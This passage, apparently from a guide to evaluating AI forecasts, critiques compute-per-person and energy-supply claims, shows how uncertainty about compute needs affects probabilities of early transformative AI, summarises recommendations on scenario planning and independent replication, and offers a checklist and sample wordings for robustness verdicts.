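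Sharma's figures don't support his conclusion that a Type I civilisation would have many orders of magnitude more machine thinking per person than biology provides. Such a civilisation would have one brain-equivalent per person if it used 1% of its energy on AI, ten if it used 10%, and 100 if it used all of it. An unfavourable error of two orders of magnitude would reduce that 100 to one. The conclusion does hold for a Type II civilisation, which captures the whole output of a star and would have 3.8 × 10^10 brain-equivalents per person if it used 1% of its energy on AI.

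Sharma's claim that the Earth already has tens of millions of brain-equivalents doesn't hold as worded either. His estimate for 2024 is 10^5 to 10^7, with a midpoint of about a million. The claim may come from his calculation of 20 million for a world that uses 1% of its energy for AI, but data centres used only 0.24% in 2024, and most of that went to work other than AI.

His finding that the world's energy supply could support far more AI computation than exists today is more secure. All of the world's energy would support 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, which is about 1,800 to 11,000 times the AI computing capacity he estimates for 2024 (between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s). Both figures assume the same efficiency, and neither depends on a figure for the brain, so errors in those inputs can't affect the ratio. The result is robust, but it shows only that AI uses a small share of the world's energy.

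### Uncertainty in both directions

Even if a possible millionfold error made an estimate of compute needs uninformative, it wouldn't follow that advanced AI is decades away. Suppose the best estimate for some date is a hundredfold shortage of compute, a central margin of 2 OOM, and the uncertainty follows a normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of the margin | Chance that there is enough compute |
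|---|---|
| 0.5 OOM | 0.003% |
| 1 OOM | 2% |
| 2 OOM | 16% |
| 4 OOM | 31% |

The less we know about how much compute AI needs, the less confidently we can either rule out or predict its early arrival. If the central margin were −2 OOM, the percentages in the table would be the chance that compute falls short.

A sceptic can reasonably reply that a claim as large as transformative AI carries a burden of proof, and that weak evidence shouldn't move anyone far from their starting view. Karnofsky allows for this by lowering his probability of transformative AI by 2060 to 50%. On most topics, he would translate his "mild surprise" at not seeing an event into a probability of 60% to 65% that it happens. Lowering the probability to nearly zero would also require evidence, and a wide range for the compute requirement doesn't provide it.

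### Independent tests and scenarios

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than plan around one date. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and AI scenarios could be used in the same way if they are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. The RAND report rates compute trends as a highly robust signal but specific dates as a weak one, because the dates have no track record and can move by decades when an input changes slightly. It therefore favours preparations that would be useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems.

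This approach still requires probabilities, because calling a scenario plausible is a rough judgement about its probability. A break-even value can help by showing what would have to be true for the scenario to happen. Preparation also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could favour large companies over small ones, and that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

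They also want independent researchers to replicate influential forecasting models, challenge their main assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare the predictions with what happens. The institutions doing this work should not belong to the companies whose future they are predicting. The RAND report also calls for competing models with different structures.

The report's argument that the recent move towards earlier dates is a robust signal would benefit from such a test. The argument relies on several independent methods showing the same move, but some of the compute models share Cotra's method for estimating the requirement. Sarma and colleagues also note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to similar mistakes.

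### A checklist for a published claim

1. What are the target, the path, the date and the scarce resource?
2. Is each compute figure a total or a rate? If it is effective compute, which year's methods does it assume?
3. Does the requirement describe what one method needs, or the least that any method could need?
4. What range did the original source give for each central value, and is that value a mean, a median or a peak?
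5. Which supposedly separate estimates share an input?
6. At what value of each important input does the conclusion reverse, and does the evidence rule that value out?
7. Does the conclusion survive several unfavourable inputs at once, and a different plausible curve?
8. Does the summary claim more than the calculation does?

### Wording the verdict

A conclusion is robust if it holds for every combination of inputs that the evidence allows. The wording should include the point at which it would fail:

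Electricity supply does not prevent anyone from running one AI system that does as much computation as a human brain. On current chips, the system would need less power than the US can generate, for any estimate of the brain's computation from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. It would need more only if the estimate were above about 10^24 FLOP/s.

If the answer depends mainly on one input, the verdict should name that input and give its break-even value:

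Effective compute will reach 10^38 FLOP by 2036 if its growth since 2020 averages more than about 8x a year. Estimates of that growth rate range from about 4x to more than 20x, mainly because researchers disagree about algorithmic progress.

When the plausible inputs give conflicting answers and no single one decides the matter, the verdict is undetermined. The writer should give the whole range and resist adding a best guess from the middle of it:

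If automating every task requires 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP and compute grows 3.6x to 10.7x a year, there could be enough compute as early as 2032 or as late as 2052. The evidence therefore does not show whether there will be enough by 2038. Better evidence about either input would narrow the range of dates.
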